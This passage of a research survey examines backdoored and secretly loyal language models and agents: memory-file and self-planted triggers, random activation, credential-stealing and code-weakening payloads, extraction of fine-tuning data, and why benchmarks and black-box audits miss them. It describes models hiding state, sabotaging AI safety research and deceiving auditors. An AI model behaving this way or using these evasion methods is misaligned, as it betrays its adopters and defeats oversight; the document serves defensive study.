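| Tong and colleagues, rare words, 5% of data poisoned | Mistral-7B | 99.1% | 3.0% (first word), 0.9% (second) |
| Tong and colleagues, rare words, 5% of data poisoned | Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 38.3% (first), 37.8% (second) |
| Tong and colleagues, rare words, 20% of data poisoned | Llama-3-8B | 99.7% | 16.7% (first), 8.2% (second) |

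Both studies show that a model can learn to respond only to a combination of triggers, though not every model learns this reliably. With 5% of the data poisoned, the Llama model also gave the planted refusal, or something close to it, in about 36% of conversations that contained no trigger, which is often enough for any tester to notice.

Tong and colleagues also claim that the backdoor works wherever the two parts appear, but their results only partly support this. In one Mistral model, swapping the two words left the activation rate at 99.6%, but moving the second word one message later cut it to 11.8%. In other versions, the same move lowered the rate much less. A developer could presumably prevent this drop by training on more varied conversations.

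A backdoor can activate even if the user never types any part of the trigger. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was the word "dormant" in one of the model's own earlier answers. An innocent question, such as one about volcanoes, could lead the model to use the word, and the model would then answer a harmful question that it would normally refuse. Across four models and several amounts of poisoned data, questions written to draw out the word did so in 22% to 65% of cases. Once the word had appeared, the backdoor activated in 84% to 100% of cases.

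A filter that checks only what users type cannot find this trigger, but a search of complete conversation logs might. Zhang and colleagues found "dormant" in one in 500 to one in 5,000 rounds of ordinary conversation, depending on the collection they searched. Whether the word appears also depends partly on chance, so the same question about volcanoes may produce "dormant" in one session and "inactive" in the next.

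### Notes that later sessions read

Many agents keep notes in a memory file, which the surrounding software adds to the input of later sessions. A condition met in one session can therefore affect the agent's behaviour in a later one, even though the model's weights stay the same.

Take the coding agent that adds a line of verse when a file mentions marzipan. A developer could instead train it to leave a note when it sees the word, and to add the verse later, when somebody asks for a README (the file that introduces a software project).

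| Note in memory | What the session contains | What the agent does | Note left for later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | A file mentioning marzipan | Completes the task normally | "Style B" |
| "Style B" | No request for a README | Completes the task normally | "Style B" |
| "Style B" | A request for a README | Adds a line of verse | None |

Each row is an ordinary conditional behaviour that fine-tuning can teach, and the agent never has to remember anything. An engineer investigating the third session would find no mention of marzipan.

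Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, built backdoors this way. They describe them as a Mealy machine, which is a set of rules of the form

$$(s, \sigma) \mapsto (\delta(s, \sigma), \lambda(s, \sigma))$$

Here $s$ is the state recorded in memory, $\sigma$ is what the agent finds in the current session, $\delta$ gives the next state and $\lambda$ gives the action. In the marzipan example, $s$ is the note and $\lambda$ gives either normal work or the verse. The researchers trained each rule separately on single-session examples and relied on the memory file to connect them.

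In the main experiment, the agent had to collect information in one session and send it out in another, because the tools for the two steps were never available together. It had to wait whenever a step was not yet possible. The researchers supplied the trigger only once, in the first of five sessions. The four models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, completed the whole sequence correctly in 71.7% to 94.7% of trials on average. In OpenClaw, an existing agent program that adds a memory file to each new session, two of the models succeeded in 85% of trials.

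Longer sequences were less reliable for some models, because every step has to work. In a seven-session version in which the agent sometimes had to return to an earlier step, success ranged from 26% to 91%. In a simpler version, the agent had to observe three conditions in any order, one per session, and act once it had seen them all. It succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials.

The researchers simulated many of the tool responses in these controlled tests, so the backdoor would probably succeed less often in a real company. The developer would also need to know roughly which tools the agent will have. The memory file is also a weak point for the backdoor, because the adopter can read it, compare it with earlier versions or delete it.

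Deleting the file may not be enough, because a model may also store information in its outputs. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, studied models that hide state in their outputs and recover it when those outputs come back as input. A coding agent's outputs often come back this way. For instance, an agent could end its commit messages (short descriptions of code changes) with a full stop only after it had seen a certain word, and a later session could read the pattern in the project's history.

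Memory can also cause harmful behaviour in a model without a backdoor. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) describes how a researcher used a web link to plant an entry in ChatGPT's long-term memory. From then on, the macOS app sent everything the user and ChatGPT wrote to a server of his choice. *Hidden in Memory* examines similar attacks through documents, web pages and code repositories, in which a false memory stays dormant until the model retrieves it in a later conversation. Clearing the memory and starting again should remove the harmful instruction in these attacks, because it is in the stored text, but would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

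Some delayed backdoors need a counter. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) built text classifiers that behaved normally until the trigger had appeared a set number of times, then gave the planted answer about 99% of the time. Fixed weights can't keep such a count, so the researchers added a small component to the model to do it. An adopter who examines the model's structure and loading code can therefore find this kind of backdoor more easily than one trained into the weights alone.

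### Behaviour that appears at random

A language model normally picks each fragment of text at random, weighted by probability. If one fragment has a probability of 70% and another 30%, the same input will lead to the second about three times in ten. A developer could use this randomness to train a hidden behaviour that has no trigger.

Suppose 1% of the files in the training data end with a line of verse and nothing else distinguishes those files from the rest. Let $q$ be the share with the verse and $p$ the probability that the model gives to starting one. The average loss at that point is

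$$-q \log p - (1 - q)\log(1 - p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Training therefore pushes the model towards adding the verse 1% of the time, assuming that it does not simply memorise which files had one. No search for a trigger would succeed, because there isn't one.

How often the verse appears also depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less random. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A model that has learned to start a verse with probability 1% will do so in 1% of sessions at a temperature of 1, about 0.14% at 0.7 and about 0.01% at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable fragment, so the verse never appears. If a company tests the model at zero because the results are easier to compare, and then runs it at 1, its tests will miss this behaviour.

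Random activation gives an attacker no control over who is affected or when, so it is a poor way to sabotage a particular target. It would suit a payload whose effect builds up over many sessions, such as an occasional recommendation of one company's products. In an organisation with 1,000 employees who each hold 20 sessions a day, a behaviour that activates in 0.1% of sessions would occur about 20 times a day, but a tester would need many trials to catch it.

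In existing experiments, the payload sometimes appears without its trigger because training was imprecise. When Dai and colleagues left out the trigger, their agents took at least one of the planted steps in 0% to 12% of trials and attempted the final step in at most 4%.

A model's answers can still vary between runs when the temperature is set to zero. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can slightly change how the arithmetic is rounded. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this rounding can change which one the model produces. Zahran and colleagues found that changing the batch size from 32 to 8 switched 4.2% of answers between right and wrong, about the same effect as moving the date by a day.

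### When the provider changes the model

Besides replacing a hosted model, the provider can edit the system prompt or change the temperature without telling the adopter.

The provider can also treat customers differently, because it knows which account sent each request. It could send one company's requests to a different model, or add an extra instruction to that company's conversations. It would not need to train a backdoor to do this, because the condition would be a line in its server software. Showing that the advertised model has no backdoor would therefore not rule out this behaviour.

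Research on detecting replaced models has mostly looked at providers that save money by charging for a large model and answering some requests with a smaller one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why customers struggle to detect this from text alone. The provider may use a quantized copy of the advertised model, switch models only for randomly chosen requests, or evade benchmarks, for example by recognising test questions and sending them to the genuine model.

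Honest providers may use undocumented settings that alter a model's replies, which makes it harder to detect when a provider has substituted another model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two cases by looking for replies that are very improbable for the advertised model. If a provider has only lowered the temperature, all the replies in a sample of 200 will tend to look a little more typical of the advertised model. If it has sent ten of the 200 requests to a cheaper model, most replies will look normal, but some of the ten may be very improbable. The paper reports that the method needs few queries to detect the replacement of a small fraction of requests, and that it keeps false alarms under control across a range of honest providers.

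This is encouraging for customers who suspect they are being overcharged, but it would help much less against a backdoor. To judge whether a reply is improbable, the auditor needs the advertised model's probabilities, which are easy to compute only if its weights are public. More importantly, a backdoored version of the same model would give nearly the same replies to ordinary questions, especially if the developer had trained it with a drift penalty. And if the provider singled out one customer, an audit from another account would find nothing.

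### What a test passed today is worth tomorrow

A test result for an open-weight model stays valid over time, but only for the exact input tested. Zahran and colleagues reran 786 jailbreaks that had worked on a small Llama model, keeping the date and the rest of the setup fixed, and got identical responses each time. When they tried eight other dates, 54.3% of the jailbreaks failed on at least one of them, although only 2.5% failed on all eight.

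A passed test is good evidence about later sessions to the extent that they resemble the tested ones. An adopter can make them more alike by fixing the date in the template, testing at the temperature it will use, and testing whole conversations with realistic memory files. It can't control everything, since an agent will read new files and may find the real date in a log.

A test of a hosted model shows what the provider served to one account at one time. Repeating the test regularly would probably catch a careless change that affects everyone, but not reliably a provider that recognises the test or changes the model only for certain requests.

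The difference between downloaded and hosted models matters most after something has gone wrong. If an adopter has kept the full input, settings and memory files from an odd session on a downloaded model, it can replay the session and change one detail at a time until the behaviour stops. It could do this for the session in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file. With a hosted model, the replay may run on a different model from the one used in the original session.

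## What a hidden behaviour could do to the adopter

A language model produces only text, so the harm a payload can do depends on where the text goes. If a person reads it, the worst it can do directly is mislead that person. If a program runs it as a command, the same model can delete or upload files. The table sorts payloads by what the adopter has connected the model to.

| Model connected to | What goes in | What a payload could put out | What the adopter might notice |
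| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who read its answers | Questions and documents | Slanted advice, or worse answers for some users | Usually nothing in any single answer |
| A codebase | Source files and bug reports | Working code with an added weakness | A line that the task did not require |
| Tools | Files, passwords, results of commands | Commands, including uploads | An odd command or network connection in the logs |
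| Private fine-tuning data and a public service | The adopter's own training examples | Copies of those examples | A large number of similar, odd requests |

### Models that only answer questions

Suppose a company asks a model to compare suppliers' offers, and the developer has trained the model to favour one supplier whenever the choice is close. The model produces a sensible recommendation. The employee who reads it finds each argument defensible and has no neutral recommendation to compare it with.

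The bias would be visible only across many choices. If two suppliers are equally good, a neutral model should choose each about half the time. A tester would need about 780 such comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a model that chooses one of them 55% of the time (at the usual 5% significance level). Even then, the bias might be accidental rather than planted, since models pick up biases about well-known companies from ordinary training text.

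A developer could also make the model give chosen users worse answers. A coding model might give careless answers to people whose questions show they are beginners, who are the least likely to notice. Each user sees only one version, so to detect this the adopter would have to send the same request while posing as different kinds of user and compare the answers. Ordinary variation between sessions would hide a small difference.

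Employees would notice a cruder payload, such as the gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted, the first time it appeared. It could still do damage if it made every copy of a widely used model fail on the same date.

### Code that the adopter goes on to run

If the adopter builds a model's insecure code into its products, the weakness stays there until somebody finds it, even if the adopter has since replaced the model. The coding payloads in *Sleeper Agents* and BadSeek both produced insecure code.

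Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, tested how reliably five models with 8 to 117 billion weights would add a line to code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The line was harmless and only printed the word "Hacked". He gave each model 941 security bugs to fix, 613 of them from the kernel. Every model fixed all 613 kernel bugs and added the line each time, even though 463 of these bugs came from files he had kept out of the training data. No model added the line on the other 328 bugs. That result is compatible with the line appearing in up to about 0.9% of fixes outside the kernel, so a company that fixed thousands of such bugs might still see it occasionally.

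The added line typically came four lines into a function, where it looked like a forgotten debugging message. A reviewer who checked only that the bug was gone would have approved the change, but one who wanted a reason for every new line would probably have questioned it. An attacker would prefer a weakness that looks like part of the fix. Mada believes a model can learn to insert one but did not test this. It is a harder task because the weakness has to suit the surrounding code each time. Katie Paxton-Fear's ten-example experiment came closer to a real attack, since her model wrote code an attacker could exploit.

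### Agents that can act

To trigger an action, an agent's model writes a tool call, which is text that names a command and its details. The software around the model, often called a harness, carries out the command. A hidden behaviour in the model can therefore make the harness upload data even if the harness contains no malicious code.

In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Omer Goldberg of the company Chaos Labs describes connecting an altered version of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion weights), to Pi, an existing harness that he left unchanged. When a user typed "summarize today's meetings", the model output instructions for the harness to collect passwords and other credentials, along with the record of the session, and send them to an outside address. It answered other requests normally.

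Goldberg gives no activation rate and says only that the model behaves "(relatively) normally" without the trigger. His sample session shows the model reading a dummy credential from a test file, but it does not show the upload. The demonstration is good evidence that an unmodified harness will follow such a model's instructions, but weak evidence about how reliable or well hidden the backdoor was. The trigger is also a request that any office worker might make, so it would catch many victims, but a tester could easily come across it.

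According to the blogger slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the security firm ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 backdooring a model with 7 billion weights and ran it through a coding agent. The agent reportedly worked normally until a particular phrase led it to steal credentials.

In Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration, researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos directly edited about ten of a model's neurons, the small units of calculation that make up a network, without retraining it. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which he asked an agent to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then a "connection refused" error from the server triggered the hidden behaviour, and the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script. Papailiopoulos credits Anthropic's model Claude with discovering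 much of the technique, which suggests that an attacker may not need much expertise.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), by another Microsoft team, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

| Demonstration | Weights in the model | Reported cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mada | 8 to 117 billion (five models) | About $30 of computing | Extra line in every kernel fix |
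| Paxton-Fear, reported by Digital Trends | Not given | Under $100, about an hour | Code that an attacker could exploit |
| Goldberg | 0.6 billion | One day | Credentials sent to an outside address |
| ProjectDiscovery, reported by slabb | 7 billion | Under $50 | Theft of credentials |
| Papailiopoulos, reported by TechRadar | 8 billion | Not given | Outside script downloaded and run |

These people all work for companies that sell security products or advice, so they have a reason to publicise the danger. But their results are consistent with the academic experiments on planting backdoors, and the low costs are plausible because each demonstration started from a finished model. The low costs matter mainly for the risk from intermediaries who alter and re-upload models, because the developer of a large model has already spent far more on training it.

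These are demonstrations, and Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In that attack, the agent runs the outside code with the permissions it already has, so an altered model that could do little in a session without file or network access could do a great deal in one that has credentials for a company's servers.

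An upload leaves more evidence than slanted advice does. The command appears in the agent's log, if the adopter keeps one, and the connection appears in the network's records. If the developer trained a fixed address into the weights, every copy of the model will use it, so one adopter who finds the address can warn the others. An attacker could make the upload less conspicuous by using a service the agent already sends files to.

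### Private data used for fine-tuning

An adopter often fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own data, such as customer questions paired with good answers. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that the original developer can prepare the model so that it later reveals those questions. The developer only has to be able to send requests to the fine-tuned model, for example through a public chatbot, and doesn't need access to the adopter's computers or the fine-tuned weights.

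Before release, the developer trains the model to respond to a special instruction by repeating a question from its training data that begins with a given word. At that stage, the model can repeat only the developer's own questions. After the adopter fine-tunes the model on private data, the questions it learned most recently are the adopter's, and it repeats those when the developer sends the instruction to the public chatbot.

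This works because common fine-tuning software trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. For a question $x$ with the answer $y$, the loss is then

$$-\log p(x \mid \theta) - \log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

The first term pushes the model to memorise the question. A normal chatbot rarely reveals questions memorised this way, because it has learned to write answers on its turn. The backdoor lets it write questions instead. In one example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the model wrote after the special instruction and what it had learned about users' questions was 0.61 for a model without the backdoor and 0.11 for a model with it.

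The researchers tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They acted as both developer and adopter, first planting the backdoor with one public dataset and then fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from another, which stood in for the adopter's private data. In the more realistic setting, the developer did not know how the private questions began and guessed common first words such as "What" and "Generate". At best, the developer recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 questions word for word. When the developer knew all the first words and how many questions began with each, it recovered 94.9% from the largest model.

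Those are the highest figures. In a smaller trial, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights revealed 39.6% of the questions, compared with less than 10% for the same model without the backdoor. Larger models generally revealed more.

The developer also gets a lot of text that is not in the private data. The researchers measured this with a match ratio:

$$\text{match ratio} = \frac{2|p|}{|x| + |r|}$$

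Here $r$ is the model's response, $x$ is the real question closest to it, $p$ is the opening they share, and the bars mean length in word fragments. If the response and the question are each 20 fragments long and agree for the first ten, the ratio is 50%. Even when the researchers supplied real first words, the average ratio for backdoored models was only about 20% to 50%. A developer would recover many real questions mixed with invented ones, and could not always tell them apart.

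An adopter would see no loss of quality, because the backdoored models did about as well as normal ones on standard tests. It might notice the developer's requests, though. The realistic setting took 2,000 responses for each first word, so trying 50 words could mean 100,000 nearly identical requests, and the ideal setting took up to about a million. A company that watched its traffic might stop the attack early, unless the developer spread the requests over many accounts and months.

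Zhang and colleagues conclude that no defence they tried was satisfactory. Extra fine-tuning made the extraction worse, raising the average match ratio from about 10% after one pass through the private data to 63% after ten. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence, prevented the extraction, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14% to below 5%. An adopter can also test for the backdoor by asking the model in plain words to repeat its training questions. This recovered 26.7% of the questions from one backdoored model, but only 6.2% when the trigger was a nonsense phrase, close to the 4.6% recovered from a model with no backdoor.

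But the paper's appendix reports a much simpler defence. If the adopter computes the loss only on the answers, the first term in the formula above disappears and training no longer rewards memorising the questions. In the test, this reduced the average match ratio from 29.8% to 5.2%, which is lower than the ratio for a normally fine-tuned model without a backdoor. The paper's conclusion is therefore too pessimistic for adopters who control their own fine-tuning. The risk is greatest for adopters who use the software's default settings without knowing what those settings do.

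The attack is also more limited than the headline rates might suggest. It recovers questions but not answers, though the questions can contain customers' private details. It works only if the developer can reach the fine-tuned model, so a model that runs only on a company's internal network is much safer. The experiments used ordinary questions from public datasets, so they do not show how well the attack would recover a password or account number that appeared only once.

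### From fixed payloads to secret loyalties

The developer chose each of these payloads in advance, down to the line of code or the kind of data to reveal. A secret loyalty, in which the model serves an undisclosed principal, can be much more flexible.

Suppose the principal is Copperline, an imaginary maker of kettles. With a fixed payload, a model might add "Copperline makes the best kettles" to every answer about kitchens. A model with a broad loyalty would have the general aim of helping Copperline. While reviewing a contract for one of Copperline's competitors, it might fail to mention an unfavourable clause, although nobody had put contracts in its training data. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that, to do this, the model must represent who the principal is and what it wants, recognise an opportunity, judge the risk of getting caught, and choose a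 suitable action.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) describes secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions instead of carrying out one the attacker specified.

| | Fixed action | Action chosen by the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
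| Active under a narrow condition | Recommends Copperline when a user asks which kettle to buy | Does whatever would most help Copperline when a contract mentions the company |
| Active all the time | Drops its usual refusals for any request that would benefit Copperline | Looks for ways to help Copperline in every task, and acts when it expects to get away with it |

The top-left cell is an ordinary backdoor that benefits somebody. Banerjee worries more about the other three. In one of his examples, which combines a narrow condition with a wide choice of actions, a model recognises when it is helping with AI safety research, sabotages the work, and makes sure that the next model has the same loyalty.

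### The case that the threat is serious but addressable

In the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues call on AI researchers to prioritise secret loyalties. They point out that people can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that black-box audits fail to find, and that one released model consulted a particular individual's views before answering some political questions.

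They also argue that secret loyalties need technical defences in a way that open ones do not. If a developer publishes a rule telling its model to favour the developer's products, customers can go elsewhere and regulators can object, but neither can respond to a rule they don't know about. They think the threat can be addressed because a loyalty has a specific principal. A defender can test whether a model favours a particular government, which is a more definite task than looking for any fault that training might have produced by accident.

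The evidence that a hidden behaviour could do serious harm is strongest for narrow loyalties, because researchers have planted those in test models. The released model shows that one person's views can get undisclosed weight in a widely used system, but not that anyone planted a loyalty. Neither the test models nor the released model independently looked for ways to serve a principal across many kinds of work, which would do the most damage.

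### How hard a broad loyalty is to train

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that teaching a model a general aim probably takes many more poisoned examples than a simple backdoor, because the examples must teach the model what helps the principal in many different situations. More examples would give a data filter more chances to catch them.

There is some evidence against this. Models have already learned a great deal about large companies and governments, as Betley and colleagues' model had about the Terminator, so a model may need little training to act loyally towards one. The essay itself discusses Phantom Transfer, an experiment in which Draganov and colleagues (2026) told one model to love the United Kingdom, had it answer ordinary questions, and removed every answer that openly referred to the country. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers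 still became more favourable to the UK. This happened even across model families, where subliminal learning generally fails, and even after another model had paraphrased every answer.

But the resulting models expressed a sentiment, such as naming the UK as their favourite country. Planning how to advance British interests without getting caught is very different, and nobody knows whether the method could produce it. The argument about the number of examples also offers little reassurance to an adopter who suspects the developer, because the developer controls its own training data.

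The training could also teach the wrong loyalty. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants a model to subtly favour North Korea's leader, but only when discussing subjects such as sanctions and nuclear policy. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, and users would soon notice. He thinks this risk is unlikely to stop attackers, citing two experiments in which planted loyalties stayed within their intended bounds. Those experiments were Phantom Transfer and a study of narrow loyalties, so they provide little evidence about whether broad loyalties would also stay within bounds.

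Breadth also makes a loyalty easier to find in some respects. A tester does not have to guess a trigger if the loyalty is always active. They can give the model matched tasks, such as reviewing the same contract once with Copperline's name and once with a competitor's, and look for a consistent difference. A model that is good at judging risk might behave impartially in such an obvious test. But it would still have to reason about whether to act, and the essay suggests that white-box methods could look for signs of that reasoning.

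### The defenders' advantages, and who has them

Banerjee expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years, mainly because a secretly loyal model could train its loyalty into its successors once AI systems can do AI research. He is particularly worried about executives at AI companies and governments using secret loyalties to concentrate power. For most adopters today, such as a company that uses a model to write code or compare suppliers, this is a more remote danger than a stolen password.

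He also thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, his term for harmful goals that arise in training without anyone intending them. He gives five reasons. Defenders might be able to repeat the attacker's procedure and learn what traces it leaves. They can monitor the instructions people give to AI systems that do research, since an attacker would probably use one to plant the loyalty. Models from different companies are unlikely to serve the same principal, so they can check each other. Once investigators trace a loyalty to an attacker, they can stop that person from trying again. Finally, there are few plausible principals. He estimates that there are about 25 that deserve priority, or 500 to 2,000 if defenders include every technical insider with access to training.

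These advantages mostly help a developer that is trying to catch a disloyal employee or an intruder. An adopter cannot read the instructions that a developer's staff give to their AI systems, and it cannot dismiss those staff. If the developer planted the loyalty as policy, nobody inside the company has a reason to look for it. Banerjee himself calls the first reason a weak claim, and doubts that AI companies have the monitoring that the second would need.

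Comparing models is more useful to an adopter. A company can ask models from two developers to compare the same suppliers, and have a person review the cases where they disagree. This works only if the models are independent. Many open-weight models are fine-tuned versions of another developer's model, and two with the same origin might share a loyalty. Phantom Transfer suggests that even a model from a different family could pick up a bias if its developer trained it on the biased model's answers.

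An adopter can also test for loyalty to each principal on the short list, starting with the developer and its government. This takes more work than trying a suspected trigger phrase, which can be done in seconds. The tester has to compare the model's behaviour over many kinds of task and separate a planted preference from the opinions that any model picks up from its training text.

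## Testing a model by querying it

Most adopters judge a model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. The score is an average, so a backdoor can change it only through the tasks that contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is "copper kettle" and one question in a million contains it. A benchmark of 10,000 questions then has a 99% chance of not containing the phrase at all. If one question does contain it, a wrong answer lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the roughly two points that scores move when a tester changes the date in the prompt.

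*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications. But random checks miss behaviour on rare inputs, and the company may have built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount, a service it could then sell to applicants.

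A good benchmark score should therefore barely change an adopter's estimate of the chance that a model has a backdoor. Suppose the adopter puts that chance at 1%, and that a clean model would pass the benchmark 95% of the time and a backdoored model 94.9% of the time. After a pass, the estimate should fall to about 0.999%.

### How many calls a test needs

Let $q$ be the chance that a single call shows the hidden behaviour. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent calls is

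$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Setting this to 95% gives $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1 - q)$, which is close to $3/q$ when $q$ is small.

| Rate of the behaviour | Calls for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 5,000 calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.5% |

By the same rule, if a tester makes $n$ calls and sees nothing odd, rates above about $3/n$ are unlikely, but lower rates remain possible. Mada's 328 clean fixes outside the Linux kernel were therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.9%.

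The value of $q$ is the product of the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, the activation rate, and the chance that the tester notices the payload. If a reviewer spots a planted weakness in only one of every five pieces of code that contain it, the test needs five times as many calls as it would if the reviewer spotted every one.

An organisation with 20,000 sessions a day makes 300,000 calls in 15 working days. Its logs, if somebody examines them, therefore soon provide more evidence than any test it is likely to run before deployment.

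### Searching for an unknown trigger

Testing a model on ordinary inputs won't reveal a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. An attacker might choose a meaningless string as the trigger and put it in a web page that an agent will read. The tester would then have to guess the string. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, each fragment added to the trigger multiplies the number of possibilities by 100,000.

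| Fragments in the trigger | Possible strings | Time to try them all at a million queries a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10^5$ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | $10^{10}$ | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | $10^{15}$ | 32 years |
| 4 | $10^{20}$ | 3 million years |

A million queries a second is also far more than an ordinary adopter could manage with a large model.

The search is much shorter if near-matches also activate the backdoor. Suppose any of 100 similar fragments would work in each of the four positions. Then $10^8$ strings would activate the backdoor, and a tester trying random strings would need about $10^{12}$ attempts, or 12 days at the same speed. The search would be even shorter if each correct fragment visibly changed the output by itself. The tester could then find the fragments one at a time, in at most 400,000 queries.

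Some real backdoors are this loose. Hughes and colleagues found that many random fragments activated their backdoor. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a model to declare its love for a politician after the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset". After about 1,000 training examples, the model also made the declaration on 21% of inputs without the sentence, and after 16,000 examples it did so on 1%. At that rate, a tester would still have a 95% chance of seeing the declaration within 300 ordinary calls, but a patient developer could lower the rate further by training for longer or adding near misses to the training data.

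Guessing likely triggers also helps. An attacker usually wants a trigger, such as a company's name, a date or a political topic, that will appear in the inputs they are targeting. If the correct trigger activates the backdoor 70% of the time, trying each candidate three times gives a 97% chance of activating it when the guess is correct, so a tester could check 10,000 candidates in 30,000 calls. This works well for short phrases but is harder when the trigger is a situation that takes several messages to set up.

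### An audit of planted loyalties

Lamerton and Roger's main experiment used a trigger of that kind. They trained models to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on those views would help a particular politician. In all other conversations, the models were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants. This is a narrow secret loyalty because the condition is flexible but the type of payload is fixed.

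The researchers fine-tuned three Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. Some of the conversations showed the loyal behaviour, and the rest were near misses in which the model refused because the user either had no extreme intent or supported a different politician. A drift penalty kept the models close to the originals on ordinary conversations. The researchers also trained a version of the 7-billion-weight model without the near misses.

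| Model | Loyal behaviour when the condition was met | When the condition was absent | When the politician was a different one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, no near misses | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |

Without near misses, the loyalty spread to politicians who resembled the intended one. It also appeared in 39% of conversations with users who wanted to harm him. The model seems to have learned to respond to extreme talk about the politician, whether the user supported or opposed him.

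Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their inputs and outputs. They tried five static techniques, with prompts written in advance. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, wrote the start of its answer, wrote the start of a supposedly private scratchpad, had it continue a text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. For each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge, they collected 30 completions, three for each of ten prompts.

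| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any model and technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | 33% |

The 17% came from directly questioning the middle model. Averaged over the five techniques, detection at level 4 was 3% to 6% for each model. Zero detections in 30 completions are compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Pooling the techniques gives 150 completions per model at each level, and zero detections in 150 lower that limit to about 2%.

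A confession counted as a detection only if it named the politician, the condition and the behaviour, because models often invent hidden objectives when asked leading questions. Another model made the first judgement, and the researchers confirmed only 71 of the 106 detections it reported. The techniques also mostly involved asking the models to describe their loyalty, whereas the training conversations had taught them to act on it, and a model might be unable to describe a habit it reliably shows.

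The automated audits tested behaviour more directly. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, uses one model to play a user over several turns and then scores the conversation. The researchers ran 20 audits per model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, the scores didn't reliably separate the trained models from the originals. Reading the conversations confirmed that the loyalty never appeared at levels 1 to 3. At level 5, the three main models showed it in 40%, 50% and 40% of audits.

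Even those figures are hard to interpret. The smallest original model had no planted loyalty, but it gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits because it was easily persuaded to help. The researchers could discover this because they had the original models, but an adopter usually has no clean copy of a model it suspects. A post on the experiment, also titled *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, adds that in a smaller round of audits the trained models usually looked more benign than the originals, perhaps because training on the near misses had made them refuse more often.

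The audits did better at confirming a specific suspicion. The researchers gave Petri the full details of the middle model's loyalty, then repeated the audit naming four other politicians instead. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. The static techniques had a detection rate of 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others.

An auditor without those details could in principle test every combination of principal and condition. With the 25 principals that Banerjee would prioritise, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 50,000 conversations. With his upper figure of 2,000 principals, it would take 4 million. Lamerton and Roger consider such an unguided search too expensive and suggest ruling out unlikely candidates first.

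### Screening the training data

Examining the training data worked better than questioning the models. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones at three concentrations and trained a new model with 7 billion weights on each mixture. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked it to rate, from 1 to 5, how concerning each conversation was as training data. The instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians.

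| Poisoned share of the data | Activation rate | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 |

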